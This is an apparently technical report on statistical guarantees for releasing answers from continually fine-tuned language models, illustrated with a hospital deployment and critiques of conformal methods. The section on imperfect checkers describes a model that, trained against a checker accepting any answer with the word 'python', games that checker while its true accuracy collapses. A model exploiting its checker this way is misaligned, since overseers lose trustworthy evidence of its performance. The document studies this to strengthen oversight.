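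All past cases have equal weight in this bound, so it recovers slowly from a sudden change. Suppose a new guideline shifts the distribution by 0.2 after 10,000 cases. The guarantee drops from 80% to 40%. It returns to 60% after 10,000 new cases and reaches 76% after 90,000. The hospital could restart its record on the day the guideline takes effect, provided it chooses that date without looking at the scores. When no such date is known and the scores come from a model trained on separate data, *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (Liang, Ren and Chen, 2026) uses drift detection to update the calibration data.

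The appendix result does not cover most feedback from users, because it assumes independent cases. When a model learns from its users and they react to what it has learned, each new question depends on the current version, which depends on earlier questions. A vendor's update that does not depend on the hospital's own cases is an exception. If doctors ask different questions after such an update, the cases can still be independent, and the bound applies with the distance that the update caused.

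## Certifying a language model that is fine-tuned between rounds

Rolling conformal prediction needs exchangeable cases, which a hospital cannot count on if its doctors adapt their questions to the model. Conformal Selective Acting, which Khosravi and Huo published in May 2026, does not require exchangeability. It selects which answers from a continually fine-tuned model the hospital may release. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, at every round simultaneously, the failure rate among released answers is at most α plus a margin that shrinks as more answers are released.

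The paper's abstract names two conditions for this result. Updates must be predictable, and the failure rate must rise as the threshold gets looser. The theorem also requires that safe thresholds stay safe when the model changes, or that the hospital declares in advance how much worse they can get. The result also depends on a checker that judges each answer correctly.

### The loop and the grid of thresholds

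Each round has five steps.

1. A question arrives, and the current model answers it and scores its own uncertainty.
2. The hospital releases the answer if the score is at or below the threshold in force.
3. The checker judges the answer, whether or not the hospital released it.
4. The hospital updates its evidence about every threshold on a fixed grid and picks the threshold for the next round.
5. The hospital updates the model.

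The evidence for each threshold is an e-process, the wealth of a gambler betting that the threshold is safe. Let $A_t(q)$ be 1 if threshold q would release the answer in round t and 0 otherwise, and let $\ell_t$ be 1 if the answer fails the check. The wealth for q is multiplied in each round by

$$1-\lambda_t(q)\,A_t(q)\,(\ell_t-\alpha),$$

where the bet $\lambda_t(q)$ depends on earlier rounds only. Suppose an answer has a score of 0.2. A threshold of 0.1 would withhold the answer, so its wealth stays the same. The wealth for a threshold of 0.3 grows or shrinks as in the earlier betting test. One answer can therefore add evidence about many thresholds, including some that the hospital has never used.

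The hospital certifies a threshold when that threshold's wealth reaches a target. The main experiments use 15 thresholds and set δ to 10%, so the target is 15/0.10, or 150. This keeps the chances of a false certificate, added up across the thresholds, to at most 10%. The hospital uses the most permissive certified threshold and releases nothing until it has one. Xu and colleagues do not need this correction for the number of thresholds. *Anytime Safe PAC Efficient Reasoning* also runs one wealth process per threshold, but uses them to decide which questions can go to a model that answers without lengthy reasoning.

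### Why released answers need their own statistic

*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) distinguishes *marginal* deployment risk, the expected loss from released answers per question asked, from *selective* deployment risk, the average loss per released answer. It recommends the marginal version when there is a fixed limit on total harm, and the selective version when every released answer should come from a low-risk group. Its guarantees for both assume exchangeable data or a known kind of shift.

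The hospital's contract limits selective risk, which is the failure rate among released answers. Suppose the hospital receives 1,000 questions and releases 200 answers, of which 20 fail. The selective risk is 10%, which exceeds a 5% limit even though the marginal risk, measured over all questions, is 2%.

A betting test of marginal risk would subtract α in every round, so each withheld answer would count as a success. With a bet of 0.5, the wealth after these 1,000 questions would be about 82,000, compared with about 0.0002 under the formula above, which ignores withheld answers. The marginal test gives strong evidence of safety because the threshold is safe in the marginal sense.

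Khosravi and Huo saw the same difference when they applied Xu and colleagues' method to this problem. On simulated data with a 10% budget, released failures were 4.2% of all questions but 14.7% of released answers, so the method released about 29% of its answers. On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, the figures were 12.8% and 20.6%. The method met its own guarantee, which covers failures as a share of all questions, but the hospital's contract covers them as a share of released answers. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) also bases its test on the failure rate among released answers, for a fixed i.i.d. sample. Conformal Selective Acting does so for a stream with a changing model.

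### The premises

*Predictability* is the easiest premise to secure, and weekly fine-tuning on past cases meets it.

The *monotone failure rate* premise requires a score for which loosening the threshold never lowers the share of failures among the answers it would release. Every threshold stricter than a safe one is then also safe, so the full set of safe thresholds can be described by the loosest one, which Khosravi and Huo call the *frontier*.

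They secure this premise for the model that answered the held-out questions by using isotonic calibration, which merges neighbouring scores until the failure rate on those questions never falls as the score rises. Predictable updates do not guarantee that the premise holds for the updated model, since even a perfectly predictable update can produce a model that is most consistent when it is wrong.

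Some models already give consistent but wrong answers to hard questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, sampled 64 answers to each of 198 graduate-level science questions. On the questions where a small Llama model's answers agreed most, the most common answer was right only 28.6% of the time, less often than on the questions where they agreed least. That group of questions was small, but larger models also give confident wrong answers. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that, in its worst setting, the majority answer was wrong on 48% of the questions where at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed. The score in Khosravi and Huo's experiments relies mainly on agreement among five to eight answers. Given the Llama pattern, isotonic calibration would merge the groups, leaving few thresholds to choose from.

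*Frontier stability* requires that a threshold which has become safe remains safe through later updates.

The *checker* must be correct and must run in every round, because the hospital learns about looser thresholds only from answers it withheld. If it checked only released answers, the controller could never loosen its threshold, and a hospital that started with no certified threshold and no earlier test data would never release anything. The checker can run late or in batches, provided the model and score learn only from checked examples. It can instead run on a random fraction of rounds, but the wait is then proportionally longer.

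### What carries a certificate to the next version

As in the earlier betting test, reaching the target is good evidence only that the threshold was safe in at least one round so far. The certificate applies to the next version only if the frontier is stable. The appendix states that predictability and the monotone failure rate each concern a single moment, and do not imply that the frontier stays the same or rises from one round to the next.

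Suppose the hospital certifies a threshold in January, when 2% of the answers below it fail, and an update in February raises that rate to 8%. The update was predictable, because the hospital prepared it from past data, and looser thresholds may still have higher failure rates than stricter ones. But the certified threshold is now unsafe for a 5% budget. In the basic version of the method, certificates are permanent, so the hospital keeps using the threshold even as the threshold's wealth collapses. If the hospital had released 1,000 answers in January, its overall failure rate would pass 5% after about 1,000 more answers.

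Fine-tuning can plausibly cause such a change. The hospital's model is trained by *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards*, in which a model earns a reward when an automatic checker accepts its answer. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model this way on mathematics. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its overconfidence increased. A threshold of 0.95 would have released far more answers after training than before. Their study measured confidence from the probability of the text, but agreement among samples has a similar problem. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found that reasoning makes a model's errors more consistent. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found that, among confident answers from two instruction-tuned models, agreement separated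 right from wrong barely better than chance.

Khosravi and Huo allow for some deterioration with a *drift budget*, the number of percentage points by which the failure rate at a certified threshold may exceed α. They add this budget to the guaranteed limit, so with α at 5% and a drift budget of 3 points, the hospital could claim only that its failure rate stays below 8% plus the margin for chance.

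In one experiment, a mathematics model answered eight batches of 100 problems, with fine-tuning between batches. The frontier fell after three of the seven updates. The falls in the success rate near the frontier added up to about 40 percentage points, and the appendix recommends using this total as the drift budget for a stretch without restarts. Since α was 40% in that run, the theorem would guarantee a failure rate of at most 80%, plus the margin, whereas releasing every answer gave a failure rate of 51%.

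Khosravi and Huo set the drift budget to zero in their experiments. They describe the total drift of 0.40 as consistent with bounded drift, but seven updates are too few to establish that. At the same pace, a year of weekly updates would bring the total to about 3. Some of the apparent falls in success rate may be due to chance, because a rate estimated from 100 problems has a standard error of about 0.05. Better estimates would need larger batches between updates.

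### Restarting the evidence

The alternative, the restarting variant, discards old certificates on a fixed schedule. It divides the stream into epochs, and at the start of each epoch it resets every wealth to 1 and revokes every certificate. The hospital then releases nothing until a threshold passes again. Khosravi and Huo estimate that each restart loses about 100 to 400 rounds.

The suggested epoch length is 1,000 to 2,000 rounds under moderate drift, and 200 to 500 rounds when the model changes quickly. With the longer epochs, the hospital would release no answers for 5% to 40% of the time. With the shorter ones, it would release none for at least 20% of the time, and some epochs would end before any threshold had passed.

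Frontier stability remains necessary within each epoch. A hospital that receives 200 questions a week and updates weekly would go through five updates in an epoch of 1,000 rounds, so each certificate would still have to remain valid across several new versions. The hospital must also fix the restart schedule in advance, so it cannot restart whenever the frontier falls. It could watch for warning signs, such as a rising failure rate or a score that has become worse at predicting failures. Khosravi and Huo treat a 20% rise in the score's prediction error as a reason to restart early, but their theorem does not cover restarts chosen this way.

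Each restart also raises the wealth needed for a certificate, because all the epochs must share one failure probability. With the same δ and grid, the required wealth is about 247 in the first epoch and about 667,000 in the fifty-second. Since wealth grows exponentially, the fifty-second certificate takes about 2.4 times as long as the first.

### How long certification takes

Khosravi and Huo prove that the average wait for a certificate is at most

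$$\frac{4\,\big(\ln(1/\delta_q)+1\big)}{\eta^2}$$

rounds. Here $\delta_q$ is the failure probability allotted to one threshold, 1/150 in the experiments. The margin η is the share of answers that the threshold would release, multiplied by the gap between α and its true failure rate.

For a 5% budget and a true failure rate of 1%, η is at most 0.04, and the bound is about 15,000 rounds. For a 20% budget and a true rate of 10%, η is at most 0.10, and the bound is about 2,400 rounds. These figures assume the threshold would release every answer. If it would release half, η halves and the bound quadruples.

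The actual wait should be shorter than this upper limit. The table's estimate of the actual wait is the log of the target divided by the average growth in log wealth, as in the earlier betting examples.

| | 5% budget, 1% true rate | 20% budget, 10% true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Proven bound, all answers below the threshold | 15,000 | 2,400 |
| Proven bound, half of answers below the threshold | 60,100 | 9,600 |
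| Estimated wait with the method's own bet | 2,850 | 350 |
| Estimated wait with the best fixed bet | 203 | 137 |

The method's bet is cautious when failures are rare. It divides the estimated gap between α and the failure rate by (1 − α)², whereas the fastest-growing bet divides it by α(1 − α). The method therefore bets a quarter of the fastest-growing amount at a 20% budget, and about a nineteenth at a 5% budget. The quoted delay of 100 to 400 rounds after a restart is realistic for large budgets but far too short for the hospital's contract. At 200 questions a week, 2,850 rounds take about 14 weeks, and the proven bound of 15,000 rounds takes about 75. A restart every 1,000 or 2,000 rounds would usually come before the first certificate.

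Khosravi and Huo call their certification time rate-optimal because no method can improve on its dependence on δ and η by more than a constant factor. The table shows how large that factor can be in practice. For usefulness, they also prove that if the frontier never falls, the number of answers lost while waiting does not grow with the length of the deployment. But with the constants in the proof and a margin of 0.04, that number is about 14.6 million for each safe threshold.

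The hospital can shorten its first wait by starting the wealth processes on calibration cases, as Khosravi and Huo did. After an update, those cases provide evidence about the new version only if that version answers them too.

### Tests on recorded answers

The largest experiment used eight sets of questions in medicine, finance, law, science and mathematics. Models that received no further training answered between 565 and 2,880 questions per set. Khosravi and Huo then replayed the answers in ten random orders at each of six budgets from 5% to 30%, for a total of 480 streams. Each stream repeated the answers 30 times, so it ran for about 17,000 to 86,000 rounds.

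Conformal Selective Acting had no violations in the 480 streams, while the weighted conformal method of Barber and colleagues had 142. Conformal risk control also had none, but it released nothing in 26 of the 48 combinations of question set and budget. Adaptive conformal inference, which controls a long-run average, and four other online rules each had violations in 32 to 34 of the 48 combinations. Some of these methods do not guarantee that the running failure rate stays under the budget at all times, so their violations mainly reflect that they solve a different problem.

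Conformal Selective Acting also released nothing in 15 of the 48 combinations, so 150 of its 480 clean streams contain no released answers. The main comparison avoids these cases by using a different budget for each question set. Khosravi and Huo describe each budget as the smallest at which at least one of three methods with fixed calibration data releases answers, but on two of the eight sets all three release no answers at the reported budget. At these budgets, Conformal Selective Acting released 53% of answers on average.

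These replays cannot test frontier stability because neither the model nor the score function changed. The repetition also makes the evidence look larger than it is. On the smallest set, the method released about 280 of 565 answers, and 8.2% of the released answers failed. The standard error of that rate is 1.6 percentage points, and replaying the same answers 30 times does not reduce it.

### Tests with live fine-tuning

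In five further runs, after every 100 questions, Khosravi and Huo fine-tuned the model on the answers that had passed the check. These runs contain 10,300 questions in total.

| Questions | Model | Number | Budget | Failure rate if all released | Share released | Failure rate among released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 800 | 40% | 51.2% | 53.3% | 32.2% |
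| MedQA (medicine) | Med42-8B | 2,000 | 25% | 28.7% | 52.0% | 19.8% |
| HEAD-QA (health licensing) | Med42-8B | 4,000 | 30% | 28.5% | 90.9% | 27.2% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | Llama-3.2-3B | 2,000 | 15% | 19.0% | 64.7% | 10.1% |
| CaseHOLD (law) | Saul-7B | 1,500 | 35% | 38.3% | 59.7% | 28.5% |

The method had no violations in 100 streams, 20 for each run. Outside the MATH run, the best alternative without violations was Learn Then Test, which chooses a threshold from fixed calibration data and released between 14% and 62% of answers. On HEAD-QA, releasing every answer gave an average rate of 28.5%, so a method was hardly needed to meet the budget on average, but the running rate still crossed 30% in seven of the 20 streams.

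This experiment is the closest to the hospital's situation, and it shows that a predictable update schedule is practical with real fine-tuning, but it is weaker evidence about certificates that become outdated. Khosravi and Huo lengthened each stream fivefold by replaying the recorded answers in five shuffled passes, which restores much of the exchangeability that the method is supposed to do without. Unless the shuffling kept each version's answers together, which their description does not mention, it mixed early and late versions throughout the stream, so a sudden deterioration after an update would be spread evenly over the whole replay.

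The count of violations is also lenient. It excludes the first 500 released answers, which is two and a half weeks at a hospital that releases 200 a week, although the contract treats an early cluster of failures as a breach. In the MATH run, it also excludes any excess over the budget that falls within the theorem's margin for chance. The running failure rate in that run reached 57.7% in at least one stream after the first 500 answers, against a budget of 40%. Khosravi and Huo give no numerical constants for their margin. A 95% margin for all rounds, built as in the earlier martingale example, would be about 6 points at 500 answers, so the 17.7-point excess would be well above it.

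### Sixteen difficult orderings

Khosravi and Huo also arranged recorded answers to make drift severe, for example by placing the easy questions before the hard ones. They used four orderings of MedQA at three budgets and four orderings of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, at a 5% budget. One of the MedQA orderings was random, so three of the sixteen cases were not adversarial.

With ten streams for each case, Conformal Selective Acting had no violations in 160. The other methods all had some.

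| Method | Cases with a violation | Cases with nothing released | Violations in 160 streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal Selective Acting | 0 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 0 |
| Conformal risk control | 4 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 36 |
| Learn Then Test | 4 of 16 | 10 of 16 | 40 |
| Weighted conformal prediction | 12 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 99 |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 15 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 135 |
| Release everything | 16 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 160 |

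The abstract describes the method as non-refusing on every cell, but it refused in nine of these sixteen. Eight of the nine are probably the MedQA cases at 5% and 10%, since the method also released nothing on MedQA at those budgets in ordinary random order. Refusing may well be the right decision when no threshold is safe, but it leaves seven cases, or 70 streams, as evidence of safe release under severe drift. The method did better than conformal risk control and Learn Then Test, which refused about as often and still had violations. The model was again frozen, so these orderings test only drift in the questions.

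### At a 5% budget

The main medical tests use budgets of 20% on recorded answers and 25% or 30% with live fine-tuning, well above the hospital's 5%. At 5%, the method released nothing on seven of the eight sets of recorded answers, including all four medical ones. The exception was GSM8K, where the model failed on only 5.0% of questions to begin with. The method released 72% of the answers in that set, and 2.6% of those released failed.

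The best medical result near the contract's 5% level is on MedNLI, a benchmark for drawing inferences from clinical notes. With a 10% budget, the method released 19% of answers, and 6.5% of those released failed. A hospital using these models under a 5% contract would therefore have a safe system, but it would release no answers to doctors. In the reported results, every live fine-tuning run used a budget of at least 15%.

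### With an imperfect checker

The guarantee concerns failures that the checker finds. Khosravi and Huo tested a noisy checker only on simulated data, where they set a 30% budget and randomly reversed up to 20% of the checker's verdicts. The reported failure rate among released answers stayed below 27% in every run, while the share of answers released fell from 60% to 35%.

A 5% failure budget allows much less checker error. If the checker reverses 5% of its verdicts, even a perfect model appears to fail 5% of the time, and no threshold can be certified. If it reverses 2%, the true failure rate must be below about 3.1% for any threshold to be certified.

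Real checkers can be worse than that. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of such errors. Rule-based checkers for mathematics accepted only 86% to 93% of correct answers on average, so a perfect model would appear to fail on at least 7% of problems. Accepting wrong answers is more dangerous, because it makes an unsafe threshold look safe. One language model used as a checker accepted 33.6% of wrong mathematics answers. If it never rejected a correct answer, a measured failure rate of 5% would correspond to a true rate of about 7.5%.

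Random reversals also don't capture how fine-tuning can exploit a fixed weakness in a checker. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python". A model trained against it had a true accuracy of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for one trained against a correct checker. Conformal Selective Acting would record almost no failures from the first model and would certify its loosest threshold. Every update would be predictable, and the frontier would appear to rise.

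Checking only some of the answers delayed certification and coincided with more violations, even though the verdicts were correct. Khosravi and Huo ran 20 streams of mathematics problems at a 40% budget for each of four checking rates. The wait for the first certificate grew from 70 rounds with full checking to 705 when they checked a random tenth of the answers, as the theory predicts. Violations occurred in one stream with full checking, three when they checked half of the answers, and six when they checked a fifth or a tenth. With δ at 10%, the theorem allows violations in up to 20% of streams, or four in 20, so six could still be chance. The paper reports zero violations for its main experiments, but those totals don't include these streams.

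## When the change is small or its probabilities are known

In Conformal Selective Acting, the hospital links an old certificate to a new model by setting a drift budget, a limit stated in advance on how much worse a safe threshold may become. Other methods rely on similar assumptions. If the distribution of cases can shift only a little in each round, old cases remain informative about the next round, and bounding the shift also bounds the loss of coverage. If the change comes from the model's own choices, the operator may be able to calculate it from how often each version makes each choice, and then reweight the old records to match the new version.

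### The price of slow drift

Barber and colleagues, whose electricity forecasts lost coverage when the data drifted, prove how large such a loss can be. The operator gives each past case a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, chosen without looking at the data and usually larger for recent cases. The new case has weight 1, so the share of case i in the total is

$$\tilde w_i=\frac{w_i}{w_1+\dots+w_n+1}.$$

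The threshold is the lowest number for which the cases scoring at or below it hold at least 1 − α of the total weight. Nobody knows the new case's score yet, so it counts as infinitely large. Let S be the list of all n + 1 scores, and let $S^{(i)}$ be the same list after case i and the new case trade places. Then

$$P(\text{the set contains the correct answer})\;\ge\;1-\alpha-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde w_i\,d_{TV}\big(S,S^{(i)}\big).$$

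This holds for any data whatsoever. If the data are exchangeable, every distance is zero and the weights cost no coverage.

Only one step of the standard argument fails without exchangeability, the claim that the new case is as likely as case i to have a "strange" score. The proof replaces this claim with a bound on how far the two probabilities can differ. Swapping the new case with case i turns one event into the other, and total variation distance limits how much the probability of any event can change, so the two probabilities differ by at most the distance between S and $S^{(i)}$. A weighted average of these bounds over all the cases gives the sum above.

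For independent cases, each distance is at most twice the distance between the distributions of case i and the new case. Suppose the distribution moves by at most 0.001 per round, meaning that no event's probability changes by more than 0.1 percentage points from one case to the next. The distribution of a case from k rounds ago is then at most 0.001 × k away from that of the new case. The table applies the bound with α at 10%, and its last two rows use 100 past cases.

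| Weights on past cases | Most coverage lost | Share of weight on the new case | Guaranteed coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, last 100 cases | 10.0 points | 1.0% | 80.0% |
| Equal, last 30 cases | 3.0 points | 3.2% | 87.0% |
| Shrinking by a factor of 0.95 per round | 3.7 points | 5.0% | 86.3% |
| Shrinking by a factor of 0.9 per round | 1.8 points | 10.0% | 100%, because the set contains every answer |

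A factor of 0.9 loses the least coverage to drift, but it puts slightly more than 10% of the weight on the new case. The weights on the known scores then total less than 90%, so the threshold is infinite. Discarding old cases reduces the loss from drift, but discarding too many leaves too few scores to set a finite threshold. With drift of 0.001 per round, the best compromise is to weight about the last 30 cases equally, which still cannot guarantee more than about 93.8% coverage unless the set contains every answer. An operator who wanted 95% would need drift below about 0.0006 per round.

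Decaying weights are more useful after a sudden change. If the weights shrink by a factor of ρ each round, the loss of coverage k rounds after the last change is at most $\rho^k$, however large the change was. With ρ at 0.95, the loss is at most 4.6 points after 60 new cases. In the earlier example, rolling conformal prediction, which weights all past cases equally, needed 90,000 new cases to return to within 4 points of its original guarantee.

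On the electricity data, Barber and colleagues used weights that shrank by a factor of 0.99 with each older case. This raised coverage from 85.2% to 89.0%, against a target of 90%, and made the intervals about 7% wider. When they also gave recent cases more weight in fitting the model, coverage was 89.3% and the intervals were about 7% narrower than the original ones. In simulations with two abrupt changes, the same two steps raised coverage from 83.5% to 88.4% and then to 90.6%.

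### Distances that nobody can measure

The bound depends on distances that the operator does not know. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is meaningless when these distances are large, and they leave open whether an operator could tell from data that coverage is likely to hold. They suggest that qualitative knowledge is usually enough to choose weights, since decaying weights suit any gradual drift. That advice is reasonable, but a coverage guarantee also requires a numerical bound on the distances.

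A bound on the drift is hard to obtain because each round supplies only one case from its own distribution. Distinguishing a failure rate of 5.0% from one of 5.1% with ordinary confidence takes roughly 745,000 answers at each rate, and the hospital sees one answer per round. It could compare whole months of past records, but last year's drift doesn't establish how far the distribution will move next week. For independent cases and weights that shrink by a factor of 0.99, guaranteeing a loss of at most one percentage point would require drift below about 0.00005 per round. The electricity results are encouraging for that data set, but they do not verify such a limit.

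The bound is less demanding than it looks, for two reasons. First, the distances are between scores, so a change in the cases doesn't matter if it leaves the scores unchanged. More questions about knees in the skiing season would not weaken the guarantee if the model handled knees as well as everything else. Second, the data need not resemble an exchangeable sequence. In the earlier example of alternating day and night questions, suppose the two score distributions are 0.06 apart. Half of the past cases then match the next one and the other half are 0.06 away, so with equal weights the guarantee loses at most about 6 points, even though a long record would make the alternation obvious.

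The loss is also additive, which matters most for strict targets. Losing 3.7 points raises a permitted miss rate from 10% to 13.7%, or from 1% to 4.7%, which is nearly five times the original. Barber and colleagues also derive a multiplicative bound for conformal methods that treat all cases symmetrically, under the stronger assumption that the data are contaminated in a specific way.

### When a new threshold changes the data

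A limit on change can also cover feedback if it specifies how strongly people react. *Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies an operator who adjusts a threshold λ on a fixed model, where a higher λ is more cautious. The choice of threshold changes the distribution of cases. For example, a lender that approves more applications automatically gives applicants more reason to adjust their details.

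Their main assumption is that when the operator changes the threshold, people's reactions shift the distribution of losses by at most γ times the size of the change, where γ is a sensitivity constant. The shift is measured in Wasserstein distance, the average distance the losses would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The shift can therefore change the average loss by at most the same amount.

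The operator starts at a threshold that is certain to be safe, such as one that withholds everything, and loosens it in steps. At each step it collects data under the current threshold $\lambda_{t-1}$ and moves to the least cautious λ for which

$$\widehat R(\lambda)+c+\tau\,(\lambda_{t-1}-\lambda)\;\le\;\alpha .$$

Here $\widehat R(\lambda)$ is the average loss that λ would have had on the data just collected, c is an allowance for chance, and τ, which must be at least γ, is a guard against people's reactions. The guard applies only to the distance from the last threshold used. Data collected under the new threshold already include people's reactions to it, so the next step starts with a guard of zero, and a series of small steps can reach a threshold that a single large step could not.

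Suppose the hospital withholds everything at λ = 1, and each 0.1 reduction in λ adds released failures equal to 1% of all questions. With a budget of 5%, an allowance of one percentage point and τ at 0.5, the first three steps take λ to 0.93, 0.88 and 0.83. If the hospital stops once a step is shorter than 0.02, it stops after eight steps at λ = 0.69, where released failures are 3.1% of all questions. To keep the allowance at one point with 95% confidence over up to 50 steps, it would need to check about 5,100 questions per step, even using the normal approximation. At 200 questions a week, eight steps would take nearly four years.

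Li and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold the method uses is safe and the final one is not much more cautious than necessary. They tested the method on credit data with simulated reactions, in which applicants lowered their predicted risk by 0.3 whenever that was enough for automatic approval. The risk budget was 30%, and each step used 2,000 applicants. In the simulation, they could check that γ was at most 1.38. The method kept the risk within budget, as guaranteed, when τ was at or above γ, and some lower values of τ, such as 0.5, also worked.

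A real lender could not run that check. Li and colleagues say that γ is typically unknown and that the user has to judge its likely size from knowledge of the field. The constant L in Mahrous and Di Pietro's result poses a similar difficulty, since γ must also hold for thresholds nobody has tried. The theorem also assumes that the data depend only on the current threshold, so it does not cover seasonal change or a weekly update to the model.

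Researchers in robotics face the same circularity. A controller's safety margin depends on the errors in its model of the machine, but the margin changes how the machine moves, and so changes those errors. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, give an example in which every calibration run is safe but the calibrated controller is not. The controller's model is wrong about the direction of the machine's response. The calibration runs all stayed in the safe region because they never needed a correction. The calibrated controller does make corrections, and near the region's boundary its margin makes it push harder in the wrong direction. The paper's remedy is an allowance for how much the model's error may grow with each update, derived from how sensitive the machine's path is to the controller.

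Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, instead recalibrate repeatedly while other vehicles or robots adapt to the controller. Two constants measure how strongly the safety margin reacts to the others' behaviour and how strongly that behaviour reacts to the margin. If their product is below 1, the margin converges. With a product of 0.5, each recalibration at least halves the margin's distance from its final value, so ten reduce it at least about a thousandfold. Until then, each margin reflects behaviour under the previous controller. In simulations with two and three agents, the method improved the success rate by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods.

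### Separating outside drift from feedback

Zaichyk's bound, which compares the losses in a log with the risk each model would have had one round later, covers outside drift and feedback together. For each round, $d_t$ measures how far the distribution would have moved if the learning system had done nothing, and $\kappa_t$ measures the additional movement that the system's action caused. Their total,

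$$C_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(d_t+a\,\kappa_t\big),$$

is the drift budget, where a is a constant that puts the two on the same scale. If σ describes how variable the losses are and L how strongly risk responds to movement, the expected gap is at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma}{\sqrt T}+L\,\frac{C_T}{T},$$

plus a smaller term for the error in treating the effect of actions as linear.

Zaichyk measures movement by Fisher–Rao distance, which is larger when two distributions are easier to tell apart. For a pass-or-fail outcome, the distance between failure rates of 5.0% and 5.1% is about 0.0046, while the distance between 50.0% and 50.1% is only 0.002. For losses between 0 and 1, σ and L can both be set to one half. The first term is then 4.0 points after 1,000 rounds, 1.3 after 10,000 and 0.4 after 100,000. If the distribution moves by 0.01 per round, the second term is 0.5 points in all three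 cases. The second term depends on the average movement per round, so the distribution may move a long way in total if each step is short.

Zaichyk proves that the log may not reveal this drift by using a distribution that repeatedly steps a small distance δ in one of two directions and then returns. The direction changes the next round's risk by an amount proportional to δ, but the evidence about which direction it took is proportional to δ². When δ is small, an operator can therefore face a real difference in risk with almost no chance of identifying it from past losses. Splitting the total into $d_t$ and $\kappa_t$ is even harder, because $d_t$ describes what would have happened if the system had not acted.

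### Reweighting old records

The operator does not need such a limit if they know how the probabilities changed. *Weighted conformal prediction*, which Barber and colleagues credit to Tibshirani and colleagues (2019), assumes covariate shift, meaning that the mix of questions changes but the distribution of correct answers to any given question stays the same. The operator weights each old case by its probability under the new mix divided by its probability under the old one.

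To justify this, we take the unordered collection of all n + 1 cases as given and work out how likely each case is to be the new one. Let p be the old distribution and q the new distribution. If case i is the new case, the collection has probability proportional to $q(z_i)$ times the product of $p(z_j)$ over all the other cases. Dividing by the product of p over all the cases leaves $q(z_i)/p(z_i)$, so the chance that case i is the new one is proportional to this ratio. Under exchangeability every ratio is 1, which gives the usual rank argument.

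Weighting by these ratios corrects a change of any size, but only if the operator has the right ratios. The fixed weights in the drift bound are meant for a small, unknown change. They limit the damage it does, and they do no harm to coverage if nothing changed.

An operator has to estimate the ratios for the questions people ask, but may know them exactly for the model's own actions. Suppose the hospital's model can answer briefly or in detail. The old version chose between them at random, answering briefly 90% of the time, and the new version will answer briefly 60% of the time.

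| | Brief answers | Detailed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Logged under the old version | 900 | 100 |
| Failures | 18 (2%) | 10 (10%) |
| Probability under the old version | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability under the new version | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Weight (new ÷ old) | 0.67 | 4 |

The old version failed on 28 of 1,000 questions, or 2.8%. After reweighting, the failures count as 18 × 0.67 + 10 × 4 ≈ 52, and the answers still total 1,000. The new version should therefore fail on about 5.2% of questions, which is above the 5% cap. The hospital learns this before the new version has answered any questions.

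The estimate is less certain than one from 1,000 fresh answers because most of it comes from ten failures among 100 detailed answers. Its standard error is about 1.2 points, compared with 0.5 for the old rate. A common measure of effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, gives 500.

### When the old data choose the new policy

The calculation above assumes the hospital chose the new version without regard to the log, but the log is usually part of that version's training data. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design*, formalise this problem for the design of new molecules. A laboratory trains a model on measured molecules and then uses it to choose which ones to make next, so the distribution of the new molecules depends on the old measurements. Fannjiang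 and colleagues call this *feedback covariate shift* and construct prediction sets that are valid under it with any regression model, though their method covers only one round of design.

For many rounds, Prinster and others introduced *permutation weights* in 2024. Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, give the formula. Take the unordered collection of t past cases and the new one, consider every order σ in which they could have arrived, and calculate the probability $\pi(\cdot)$ of each order under the sequence of policies. A *policy* here is a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each situation. The weight of case i is the share of that probability belonging to orders in which it comes last:

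$$p_i=\frac{\sum_{\sigma:\,\sigma(t+1)=i}\pi(z_{\sigma(1)},\dots,z_{\sigma(t+1)})}{\sum_{\sigma}\pi(z_{\sigma(1)},\dots,z_{\sigma(t+1)})}.$$

An example with two answers shows the difference. Suppose the first policy chooses a brief or a detailed answer with equal probability. After a brief answer, the next policy is brief 80% of the time, and after a detailed answer it is brief 40% of the time. We know that one answer of each kind occurred, but not in which order. Brief-then-detailed has probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, and detailed-then-brief has probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, so the brief answer came last with probability two thirds. If the brief answer actually came first, ordinary ratios use only the policy that followed it. The brief case gets a weight of 0.8/0.5 and the detailed case 0.2/0.5, so their shares are 80% and 20%. These ratios don't account for the fact that a different first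 answer would have led to a different second policy.

If the policy that collected the data never changed, and the new policy is fixed in advance, permutation weights reduce to ordinary ratios. Otherwise, the exact calculation sums over every possible order of the cases, which soon becomes impossible as cases are added. Ten cases have about 3.6 million orders, and twenty have more than two billion billion.

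### Conformal Policy Control

These weights describe the risk of a policy that somebody has already chosen. Choosing the policy with the lowest estimated risk tends to make that estimate too low. Suppose twenty candidates all have a true failure rate of 6%, and each estimate has an independent standard error of 1.2 points. The lowest of the twenty estimates will be about 3.8% on average, so a hospital that picks that policy will think it has met a 5% cap.

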